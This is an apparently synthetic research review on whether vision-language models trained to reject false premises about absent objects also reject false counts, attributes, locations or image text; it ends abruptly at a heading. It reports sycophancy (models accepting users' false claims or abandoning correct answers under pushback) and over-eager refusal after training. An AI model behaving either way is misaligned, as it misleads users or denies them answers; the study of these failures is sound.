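# Whether vision-language models trained to correct one kind of false claim about an image also correct others

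## False claims in questions about images, and training models to correct them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. People often assume something about the picture when they ask a question. For example, someone who asks "What colour is the cat?" usually assumes that there is a cat. If the picture contradicts the assumption, the question has a false premise. The model can then name a colour anyway, or it can say that there is no cat, which is called premise correction. Developers can train models to correct premises more often, and they have mostly done so with questions about absent objects. It is much less clear whether that training also helps when the false claim is about something else, such as how many people are in the picture or what a sign says.

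### Claim types

Suppose a photograph shows two people at a café table. A red bicycle leans against the wall to the left of the door, and a sign above the door reads OPEN. Each question below contains one false claim about the photograph.

| Claim type | Question | What the photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | What breed is the dog under the table? | There is no dog |
| Count | What are the three people at the table drinking? | There are two people |
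| Attribute | What make is the blue bicycle? | The bicycle is red |
| Spatial relation | What is the bicycle to the right of the door leaning on? | The bicycle is to the left of the door |
| Image text | Why does the sign say the café is closed? | The sign reads OPEN |

A user can also make a false claim after the model has answered. For example, the user asks how many people are at the table, the model correctly answers "two", and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) used this wording in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* to test whether models abandon correct answers. Such an objection is known as pushback. Unlike the questions listed in the table, it makes a claim only about the model's answer, so it gives the model no claim about the picture to check. The same reply would be good advice if the first answer were wrong.

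Researchers classify false claims about images differently. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) called MAD-Bench, with categories for absent objects, counts, attributes, scenes and text. The abstract also mentions spatial relationships, but no category covers them. A response fails a count question if it asserts *m* instances of an object when the image holds *n*, where *n* differs from *m* and is not zero. Zero is excluded because a question about three dogs in a picture without dogs is an existence error. Of the 1,000 questions, 778 concern absent objects, 32 concern counts and 24 concern attributes, so an overall score on MAD-Bench mostly reflects performance on absent objects.

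*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides false claims more finely, into thirteen types that cover what is directly visible (existence, colour, number, text), spatial and other relations, and commonsense knowledge. Its method for making false-premise questions is typical of the field. A model picks one true claim of the chosen type from the image and writes a short caption around it. A second model then replaces the true claim with a false one and writes a question that states the false claim while asking about something else. Keeping the true claim instead gives an ordinary question of the same kind.

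Types of false claims can overlap. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) change as little as possible in a correct description, so that "right" becomes "left" or a train becomes a bus. The bus is strictly an absent object, but they call this an identity error because the user plainly means the train. They also don't treat every uncorrected premise as a mistake. Someone who calls a train a bus may only want to know where it is going, and people often let such slips pass in conversation. A model that does not correct the premise may have missed the mismatch or gone along with the user.

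### Question form

A user can present a false claim to the model in three ways: by asking about it directly ("Is there a dog?"), assuming it ("What breed is the dog?") or insisting on it in a later turn. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a text-only study, shows the difference between asking and assuming most clearly. It treats a question as a request for the missing part of a fact, which may depend on another fact. In "How many eyes does the sun have?", the missing part is the number, and the premise that the sun has eyes is false, whereas "Does the sun have eyes?" has no false premise because it leaves open whether the sun has eyes.

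That distinction matters because models can reject a false claim when asked about it directly, but still accept it when another question assumes it. In one of their examples, four of five language models correctly said that tigers don't lay eggs. When asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, all five answered as though tigers did lay them.

The same thing happens with images. In an example from Qian and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, correctly states that a picture contains no cat but then describes one when asked about the cat's colour. *Antidote* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model denies that a picture contains a car but names a brand when the question assumes the car is there, even though its developers had already trained it to describe fewer absent objects.

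Newer models still have this problem. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) paired an object in each of 258 photographs with an absent lookalike, such as a magazine where the picture shows a newspaper. They tested ten models, five of them also in a mode that reasons before answering. On average, the models were right 77.78% of the time when asked directly whether the lookalike was present, but 43.51% of the time when a question about position assumed that it was. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the direct question offers "no" as an answer, while the question about position can only be answered correctly by rejecting its assumption. But both questions concern the same image and object, so a failure to recognise what is in the image cannot alone explain the gap. Wang and colleagues compare the result to a 1975 finding by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus that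 questions presupposing an absent object made witnesses more likely to report later that they had seen it.

### Why models accept premises

Most open vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. The image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, *Z*. The projector, a single matrix *W*, converts them into vectors *H = WZ* of the same size as those that represent words. The language model takes these vectors together with the words of the question and writes the answer piece by piece. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, with a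 slightly larger projector.

This design does not force the model to check a question against the picture. A model that does so has learned to in training, and ordinary training data does little to teach it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions from captions and lists of labelled objects, without the image, and included only questions with definite answers. Their instructions allowed questions about things that are clearly not in the picture, but captions and object lists describe what is there, so the questions tend to be about things that are present.

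Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, found no deliberately misleading instructions in the training data of five early models. They link this to the models' habit of answering "Yes" to almost anything. The link is only a correlation, but LISA, a segmentation model (one that marks the pixels belonging to an object), comes closer to a controlled case. Wu, Biamby and colleagues (2023), in *See, Say, and Segment*, report that LISA was built from a LLaVA model that could tell when an object was missing. After further training to always produce a segmentation, LISA marked something for every request that named an object not in the image.

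There is also a mathematical argument. The standard training loss penalises a model for giving low probability to the recorded answer. Write *Q* for the question, *V* for the image and *A* for the answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the best model that ignores the image has a loss only slightly higher than the best model that uses it, whenever the question gives most of the answer away. The difference is exactly

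$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. They also point out that the loss puts no constraint on the model's response to kinds of input that training never contains. People ask about a thing because it is visible, so a model may fill the gap by answering about the picture that the question makes most likely.

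Ahmed and colleagues make this argument about blank and mismatched images, but assume its last step rather than prove it. Extending the argument to false premises still seems reasonable, because in ordinary data a question about a dog's breed nearly always comes with an image of a dog. The model can therefore learn to treat the question itself as evidence that the image contains one.

### Three ways to train premise correction

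The most direct remedy is supervised fine-tuning on answers that correct the false premise. Developers collect images with false-premise questions, write a correcting response to each, and train the model to reproduce those responses with the same loss as before. Liu and colleagues tried an early version of this, using misleading instructions about objects, attributes and knowledge.

Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers instead, one good and one bad, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. For the *Antidote* training, Wu and colleagues got the good answer by telling the model the truth about the image and asking again, and used the model's original answer as the bad one. For an image and question *x*, training then minimises

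$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)}\right),$$

where *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under the model in training, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, *σ* is the logistic function and *β* sets how strongly the preference counts.

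In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring rule rewards each one (for example, for spotting the error), and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Li and colleagues use a variant called group relative policy optimization, which measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. They reward the right format and the right final answer, and they also have another language model grade the reasoning, because a model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that contradicts it.

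### What a model could have learned

That last worry applies to all three methods, because they score what the model writes, and different habits can lead to the same words. For example, if a model trained only on absent objects reliably says there is no dog under the café table, we still can't tell how it will answer the question about the three people.

A model trained to correct one kind of false claim may have learned to compare any claim in a question with the image. Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues built such a procedure by hand in *The Promise of Premise* (2017). They broke each question into its premises and used a classifier to check each premise against the image, so "What color is the cat's tie?" led to one check for a cat and another for a tie. "Where is the pink hat?" assumes that there is a hat and that it is pink. Given a question that assumes three people are at a table, a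 model that had learned to check every claim would say there are only two if the image shows two, and would answer the question if it shows three.

A narrower possibility is that the model checks only whether the objects mentioned are in the image, since training on absent objects requires nothing more. The photograph does contain people and a table, so the model would detect no error and list drinks for three. It would accept the blue bicycle for the same reason.

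The model may instead have learned to produce a refusal phrase when a question looks suspicious, with little regard to the image. Its response to a false count is then hard to predict, because it depends on whether "the three people" resembles the trick questions in the training data. If it does, the model will object, though its correction may be nonsense, and it will also raise a false alarm when there really are three people. If it doesn't, the model will answer as though the count were right.

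There is decent evidence that training can produce habits of this last kind. Wu and colleagues tried training their segmentation model to offer a correction for every false request. When asked for the left bookshelf in a picture with no bookshelf, the model correctly replied that the left one was missing, but added that there was a right one. They had made many of their false descriptions by swapping words such as "left" and "right", and the model had apparently learned to swap them back rather than base its correction on the image.

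*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 900 questions that the image cannot settle, 188 of them with false premises. Supervised fine-tuning raised the smallest model's refusal rate from 13.9% to 87.7%, but with one of the two prompts tested, 30.8% of that model's responses mixed refusal language with an attempt to answer. None of the trained models refused a plain request to describe an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything. But such a request contains no premise, so this test cannot show whether suspicious wording triggers the refusals.

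Developers have run into this problem and partly worked around it. In early experiments for *Antidote*, Wu and colleagues trained a model only on questions with false premises. It became overly cautious, so they added questions with true premises. Hu and colleagues had already gone further with text-only questions. Their annotators turned each false-premise question into a true-premise one with as few changes as possible, so that style alone would not reveal which premises were false. Pi and colleagues found a different shortcut in training on pushback. Plain fine-tuning to resist misleading objections taught a model to stick to its first answer even when the user was right.

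A wrong answer about the three people would not prove that the model checks only for objects, either. The model might compare every claim with the picture but count badly, so it first has to correctly answer "How many people are at the table?"

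## How a test separates general learning from narrow learning

Researchers can tell these habits apart by training a model on one type of false claim and testing it on the others. Each fact in the test needs three questions. For a photograph of two dogs, the questions could be "What are the three dogs chasing?", which has a false premise, "What are the two dogs chasing?", which has a true one, and "How many dogs are there?", which checks whether the model can count the dogs.

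Adding a photograph of three dogs makes the test stricter. The claim in each question about chasing is then true of one photograph and false of the other, so a model can't work out the answer from the wording or the picture alone. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this layout for text-only questions about whether to use a tool. It paired a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one, so each tool was right in one room and wrong in the other.

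Researchers should also run the whole test on the model before training it. Ideally, they also test a copy after the same amount of some other training, because any further training can change a model's answers.

### The train-by-test grid

In this grid, each row is a model trained on one type of false claim, and each column is a test. "Both" means that a general learner and a narrow learner would each improve on that test, and "general" means that only the general learner would.

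| Trained on | Existence | Count | Attribute | Spatial relation | Image text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | both | general | general | general | general |
| Count | general | both | general | general | general |
| Attribute | general | general | both | general | general |
| Spatial relation | general | general | general | both | general |
| Image text | general | general | general | general | both |

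Real models will probably fall somewhere between general and narrow learning, and training may help more in one direction than the other. To check whether a bicycle is blue, a model first has to find the bicycle, so training on false claims about attributes could well help it correct claims about absent objects, while the reverse is less likely.

Filling the grid takes five separately trained models. A study that trains only on absent objects fills just the top row, which is enough to show whether that training carries over to the other types. A study can use fewer models by training on four types and testing on the fifth, but this test is easier to pass because a model that has seen four kinds of error has had more chance to learn what they have in common.

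### Hits and false alarms

Filling the cells with only the hit rate *H*, the share of false premises that the model rejects, can be misleading, because *H* also rises when a model merely becomes quicker to object. The false-alarm rate *F*, the share of true premises that the model rejects, shows whether this has happened.

Psychologists have dealt with the same problem for decades. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of radiologists who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because some were readier than others to call an image positive. Signal detection theory treats such a judgement as a threshold on a scale of evidence. Here, each question would give the model some amount of evidence that the premise is false, and the model would object whenever that amount passed its threshold. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

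$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The function *z* takes a proportion and gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the area under a normal (bell-shaped) curve to its left. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64.

Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the model's average evidence on false premises and its average evidence on true ones. When *d′* is zero, the model can't tell false premises from true ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The model is reluctant to object when *c* is positive and objects too readily when it is negative. When *c* is zero, a *d′* of 1 corresponds to 69% correct on a balanced test and a *d′* of 2 to 84%, according to a conversion table in *How Finely Can Vision-Language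 Models See Biology?* (2026).

Researchers already apply these formulas to refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) counts refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) mostly moved the threshold, as the title states.

### An invented example

Suppose a model is trained to correct claims that an image contains an object that isn't there. It is then tested on new claims of that kind and on false claims about how many objects an image shows, which it never saw in training. The rates below are invented.

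| Test | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, before training | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| Existence, after training | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Count, before training | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.46 |
| Count, after training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The model now rejects four times as many false counts, but it also rejects 30% of true counts, and *d′* has fallen from about 0.36 to 0.27. A paper that reported only *H* would show only the first of these results. The threshold is almost the same on both tests, with *c* at about 0.4. So the model's tendency to reject claims has carried over to counts, but its ability to tell true claims from false ones has not.

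Simpler corrections would not show this. *H* minus *F* doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, and accuracy on a balanced test rises from 52.5% to 55%, because the model objected so rarely at first that even objecting fairly indiscriminately helps a little. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that both measures mix sensitivity with bias.

The small fall in *d′* doesn't mean much either. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of the change would be around 0.3, so the result is best read as no gain on counts. *d′* is also independent of the threshold only if the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for true and false premises. Graded confidence ratings can show whether that holds, but yes-or-no responses can't. *z* is infinite at 0 and 1, so the formula fails for a model that never raises a false alarm. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of questions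 before computing each rate.

### Two real cases

A study of language models deciding whether to act found a pattern much like the invented example. Dong and colleagues made four models more likely to say yes by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations, then trained ordinary copies of the models to reproduce those answers. On six unseen benchmarks, the copies' threshold moved towards acting in every case. Sensitivity stayed the same on the five benchmarks where the researchers could measure it independently of the threshold. Accuracy still rose, by up to six points, wherever a model was initially too reluctant to act, and it mostly held steady or fell where a model was initially too eager.

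By contrast, training on correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points on new questions of the same kind. It brought no consistent gain on the outside benchmarks, where training on shuffled answers changed the scores about as much as training on correct ones. This is a single text-only study about tools, so it doesn't establish what happens with images. It does show that a model can score better on an unseen benchmark without getting any better at telling the cases apart.

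The choice of true-premise questions also matters, as Hu and colleagues found in text-only experiments. They trained MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, on 256 false-premise questions and minimally edited versions with true premises. The share of false premises it flagged rose from 8.7% to 81.3%, but it also began to wrongly flag 23.9% of ordinary questions from another dataset, where it had flagged none before. Mixing ordinary questions into the training cut that error rate to 1.8%, but the share of false premises it flagged fell to 72.1%.

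These rates give a *d′* of roughly 1.6 without the mixing and 2.7 with it when the comparison is ordinary questions. When the comparison is the twins, whose false-alarm rates follow from the reported accuracy, *d′* is about 1.6 both with and without the mixing. The extra training apparently taught the model to recognize ordinary questions without much changing how well it judges premises. For the same reason, a vision-language model tested only against ordinary questions could look better at judging premises than it is.

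### Cross-type tests in text-only work

The closest thing to a full set of results from training on one kind of error and testing on another comes from work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish between giving up a correct answer under pushback and adopting an error in the user's question, which is close to accepting a false premise. They trained the open model Llama 2 on each kind and tested it on the other.

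The table gives the percentage of correct answers under misleading pressure. SMART, the paper's own method, rewards each reasoning step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. Group relative policy optimization, in this comparison, rewards only the outcome.

| Test | Training method | Untrained | Trained on the other kind | Training included this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User objects to a correct answer | SMART | 12.4 | 31.6 | 51.6 |
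| User objects to a correct answer | Group relative policy optimization | 12.4 | 18.9 | 36.6 |
| User objects to a correct answer | Fine-tuning on disagreement | 12.4 | 8.2 | – |
| Question contains an error | SMART | 6.8 | 35.2 | 48.4 |
| Question contains an error | Group relative policy optimization | 6.8 | 14.2 | 28.0 |

With SMART, about half of the gain on objections remained when the model was trained only on embedded errors, and about two-thirds of the gain on embedded errors remained when it was trained only on objections. With group relative policy optimization, those shares were only about a quarter and a third. Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement left the model slightly worse than no training. How much carries over therefore seems to depend heavily on the training method, even when the two kinds of pressure stay the same.

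I would not lean on differences of a few points, though.

Supervised fine-tuning on SMART's reasoning examples scored 26.4% on embedded errors after training on objections alone, but only 22.7% in the main experiment. The cross-type scores also measure only how well a model resists users who are wrong. In a separate check, Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that the model had got wrong and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. Llama 2 accepted the suggestion 72.1% of the time after SMART, 47.8% after group relative policy optimization and 35.2% after fine-tuning on disagreement. The model fine-tuned on disagreement had partly learned to distrust users, whether or not they were right.

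In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not the user had suggested an answer. They chose the suggestions at random, so some were correct and the model could not succeed by rejecting them all. They then tested the model on new question sets and on eight other influences that push it towards a wrong answer.

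Training cut the effect of users' suggestions by 86% and the effect of the eight untrained influences by 37% on average. A control model trained on its own answers to ordinary prompts showed a 12% reduction on the same eight, so part of the apparent transfer came from further training itself. Reductions across the eight ranged from 71%, for a worked example with a wrong label, to 5%, for the order of two options, where the control did just as well. Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which influences the training weakened, so similarity to the training data was a poor guide to transfer, at least in this case.

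Irpan, Turner and colleagues later used the method on Google's Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They reported how well the models resisted wrong suggestions and how accurately they answered the same questions with no suggestion. That comparison can show whether training damaged the model generally, but not whether the model learned to reject correct suggestions too. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) offers evidence that different kinds of sycophancy are separate inside a model. Changing the internal activity linked to praising the user did not change the model's tendency to agree with the user.

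Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for a link between unanswerable questions and false premises. They compared language models' internal activations on answerable and impossible maths problems, extracted the direction in which the two differed, and used it to sort the true- and false-premise questions that Hu and colleagues had written. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen flawed question scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For the premise questions, this ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models. For impossible maths and code problems, it averaged 0.94 in their main set of models.

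Some models represent both kinds of problem in partly similar ways, while in others the similarity is slight. Du and Hu did no training here, so the result shows only that there may be some similarity for training to build on. The models also often answered impossible questions as if nothing were wrong, even though their activations distinguished those questions from answerable ones.

### Confounds

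Even a well-designed grid can mislead if the training and test questions come from the same generator. When one language model writes both, a trained model can pick up the generator's phrasing or way of swapping words. Holding out a claim type doesn't help if the generator writes every type in the same style. Even length can be informative; in one set of maths problems that Du and Hu used, it almost separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones by itself. Varied wording in training also helps. When Chua and colleagues used a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction on untrained influences dropped from 37% to 20%. The best safeguard is to use test questions from a different source, preferably written by people.

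Small categories give imprecise results. On MAD-Bench's 32 count questions, for example, a measured rejection rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 57%. Du and Hu had cells with as few as one usable response, including some that showed a 100% effect, and they rightly treated every cell with four or fewer responses as anecdotal.

The judge can also score responses wrongly, especially if it rewards refusal phrases. Du and Hu first used a keyword detector, which gave credit to responses that stated a definite answer and then added an irrelevant caveat, and even to gibberish containing refusal words. Under stricter scoring, one effect shrank from 34 percentage points to 4. For false premises about images, a judge should give credit only if the response identifies the actual error, and should apply the same rule to questions with true premises.

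Perceptual errors, such as a miscount, can also look like deference to the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in text, where the rate at which a model changes its answers does not separate how far the user's claim moves it from how firmly it held its original answer.

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) blanked out images for nine vision-language models to try to separate perception errors from cases where a model notices the problem but answers anyway. In 28.1% of cases, the model registered the blank image and its output depended on the image, but it still made up an answer. The model failed to register that the image was missing in only 5.6% of cases. But a blank image is much easier to notice than a miscount, so perception errors probably account for a larger share of failures on false counts.

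Researchers can use the direct questions to restrict *H* and *F* to facts the model gets right both before and after training, so that the two scores cover the same questions. They should also report how many facts this excludes, because otherwise a model that counts correctly in only a few easy pictures could look excellent.

A single average can hide a complete lack of transfer. Suppose the invented test had nine questions about absent objects for every question about counts. Pooling them would give an *H* of 0.76 and an *F* of 0.075 after training, and *d′* would rise from about 0.7 to 2.1, even though the model had gained nothing on counts.

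## Which false claims models miss without special training

Models differ widely in how they treat false claims before any special training. The same model can correct one type of claim nearly every time and another almost never. Ma and colleagues measured this in 20 models with FPCO-Dialog, a benchmark that covers false claims about identities, attributes and locations but not about counts or text in the image.

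### One false description, repeated seven times

FPCO-Dialog contains 1,080 photographs, each with ten questions about one person, vehicle, animal or item of food. The first three questions describe the target correctly, and the other seven use the same false description. The false description misstates the target's identity in a third of the conversations (a train becomes a bus), an attribute in another third (a green train becomes a red one) and its location in the rest. The questions stay the same whatever the model answers, but its earlier answers remain in the conversation as context.

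Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, decide whether each response corrects the false description. A response counts as a correction if it points out the error or uses the right description instead. The judges get the true and false versions of the question but not the photograph, so they can't misjudge a response by misreading the picture.

Two of the researchers also labelled 360 responses by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 between the two researchers and 0.83 to 0.86 between the researchers and the judges. Both judges were among the models tested, but scoring each with only the other judge changed its result by at most about half a percentage point.

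The main measure, CorrTP@K, is the share of false descriptions that a model has corrected by turn *K*:

$$\text{CorrTP@}K = \frac{\text{responses on turns 4 to } K \text{ that correct the description}}{\text{all responses on turns 4 to } K}.$$

CorrTP@10 therefore covers all seven false turns and is a hit rate in the sense of the previous section.

### Models rarely correct false locations

Averaged over the 20 models, CorrTP@10 was about 56% for identity, 41% for attributes and 15% for location. On the first three turns, where the descriptions were true, the models objected about 1% of the time.

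That false-alarm rate is reassuring, but the true descriptions were a limited test. Some contained no location, so the model had no spatial claim to reject by mistake. In one conversation, for example, the early questions mentioned a "gray road bicycle", which only later became a "gray road bicycle on the right". The true questions also all came before the first false one, so they don't test whether a model that has started objecting would stop once the user got the description right.

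Ma and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the particular false words. They wrote two alternative false descriptions of each type for each of 30 images and tested three models on them.

| False descriptions | Identity | Attribute | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alternative set | 72% | 70% | 63% |
| Second alternative set | 78% | 76% | 54% |

Location came last with both sets. The gap between identity and attributes shrank to two points, and when the researchers picked at random between the alternatives, the order of identity, attribute, location held in only 73% of the draws. They therefore don't treat the difference between identity and attributes as general.

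The location scores in this small test are also much higher than in the main benchmark, where no model corrected more than about 34% of false locations on the first false turn. The different images may explain part of the gap, but the particular phrases probably matter too, so the 15% average shouldn't be read as a general rate for spatial claims.

Crowding made less difference overall. The average fell from 39% for images with a single clear target to 35% for images with several overlapping ones. Most of the change came from attributes, whose average fell from 50% to 34%, while identity rose slightly and location stayed low. To check a colour, a model has to look at the right object, which is harder when several similar ones overlap. A false description might also seem to fit another object in a crowded picture.

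### Differences between models and over turns

The table gives percentages for eight of the models. The first four numeric columns cover all seven false turns, and the last two compare the first false turn with the seventh.

| Model | Overall | Identity | Attribute | Location | Turn 4 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 69 | 96 | 80 | 31 | 70 | 69 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 63 | 90 | 71 | 29 | 69 | 62 |
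| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59 | 80 | 65 | 31 | 60 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49 | 82 | 53 | 11 | 59 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 85 | 46 | 13 | 51 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 42 | 37 | 9 | 37 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17 | 29 | 16 | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 14 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Newer models did not reliably correct more errors than older ones. Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their developers, each scored below an older model from the same developer. GPT-5.4 corrected far fewer errors than GPT-4o, but many more than GPT-5.

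Ten of the 20 models lost more than five points between the first false turn and the last. Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost the most, about 16 points, and three-quarters of that loss came on the second false turn. Others, such as Qwen-VL-Max, hardly changed.

A falling rate can have more than one cause. A model may stop pointing out an error because it has already done so, or it may keep letting the error pass because its own earlier answer is in the conversation. The averages for each turn don't separate these cases, and the question also changes from turn to turn.

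### Failing to see an error and failing to mention it

CorrTP@K doesn't show whether a model missed an error or noticed it and went along with the user. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the user asks which way a "sedan" is facing, but the vehicle is a pickup truck. GPT-5.4 answered "Toward the left", which is probably all the user wanted to know. Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that the vehicle was a pickup truck and gave the same direction, so a model can correct the error and still answer the question.

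Much of the difference between models probably comes from whether they mention the errors they detect. GPT-5 corrected 14% of false identities, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, corrected 82%. GPT-5 is unlikely to be that much worse at telling a train from a bus. It also raised no false alarms on the true descriptions, which is consistent with a very high threshold for objecting.

The results across turns support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 corrected 56% of false identities on the first false turn but 36% on the last, with the same photograph and false description. In at least 19% of those conversations, it corrected the error on the first false turn but not on the last, so it can't have missed the error entirely.

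Responses to false claims about location are harder to interpret. When a question placed a pizza's tray "near an oven", Qwen3.6-Plus described the crust and didn't mention the oven. It may not have checked for an oven, or it may have treated the detail as irrelevant to a question about crust. A direct question, such as "Is the tray near an oven?", would help distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues asked direct questions about absent lookalikes, but FPCO-Dialog doesn't include any.

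### Counting from memory

Models often miscount even when the question makes no false claim. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

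Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the usual answer. Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, raised the 17% average. On the six counting tasks alone, they averaged about 11%, and on animal legs they scored 2%.

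Vo and colleagues also asked the models about the false claim directly, with questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for an image of an animal with five. Across all seven subjects, the models correctly answered no 25% of the time.

Suppose an image shows a puma with five legs, and a user asks what its four legs are standing on. A model that assumes four legs because pumas normally have four will miss the false claim, even if it is willing to contradict the user. If the user correctly mentions five legs, the same model may wrongly object.

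If a photograph shows an ordinary dog, a model can reject a question about the dog's five legs from memory, without using the image. Questions about counts that vary from picture to picture, such as the number of people at a table, are therefore a better test of whether a model checks the image.

Newer models still have this problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, mostly with small counts so that counting itself would be easy. People chose the right answer for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones, while sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% and 47.5%. The best score on the altered images was 64.6%, by Google's open model Gemma 4 31B.

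The usual count accounted for 77% of the errors on altered images. If the models were simply bad at counting, their errors should have been spread more widely over the other options. Models gave the usual count for roughly two-thirds of the images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A benchmark of false counts could therefore look easier or harder depending on whether its images have parts added or removed.

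### Information that the model has but does not use

A vision-language model can miss an animal's extra leg even when information about that leg is present inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. In a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, the probe was right 95% of the time on the image encoder's output and 89% of the time on the language model's last layer. The full model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

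An image generator had added the extra legs, so the probe may have partly detected traces of the editing. On drawings of four or five plain rectangles, where no familiar animal suggests an answer, the probe reached 99% and the full model about 66%. So even without a strong memory to mislead it, this small model didn't use all the information it had.

Accuracy is also related to attention, the mechanism by which a model weights different parts of its input. In *CounterCount*, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it didn't. Alzahrani and colleagues then increased attention to those parts in 14 open models, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. They chose the best of twelve settings for each model, so this estimate is optimistic. Still, the change added no information to the image, so the models must have had some evidence that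 they weren't using.

That leaves room for training to help, but simply telling models to look has done little:

| Change | Models | Gain in accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore prior knowledge | 5 in Vo and colleagues' study | 1.9 points |
| Request to double-check the answer | 5 in Vo and colleagues' study | 2.7 points |
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16 in *CounterCount* | 4.3 points |
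| Reasoning before answering | 4 in *CounterCount* | 3.8 points |

Stronger hints could change what a model said without making it count correctly. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and an altered animal and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual count fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, because most of its new answers were also wrong. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%.

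Training a model to distrust the counts in questions could have the same effect as the hint had on o4-mini. The model would object more often, in many cases correctly, but still give the wrong number.

### Ordinary counts

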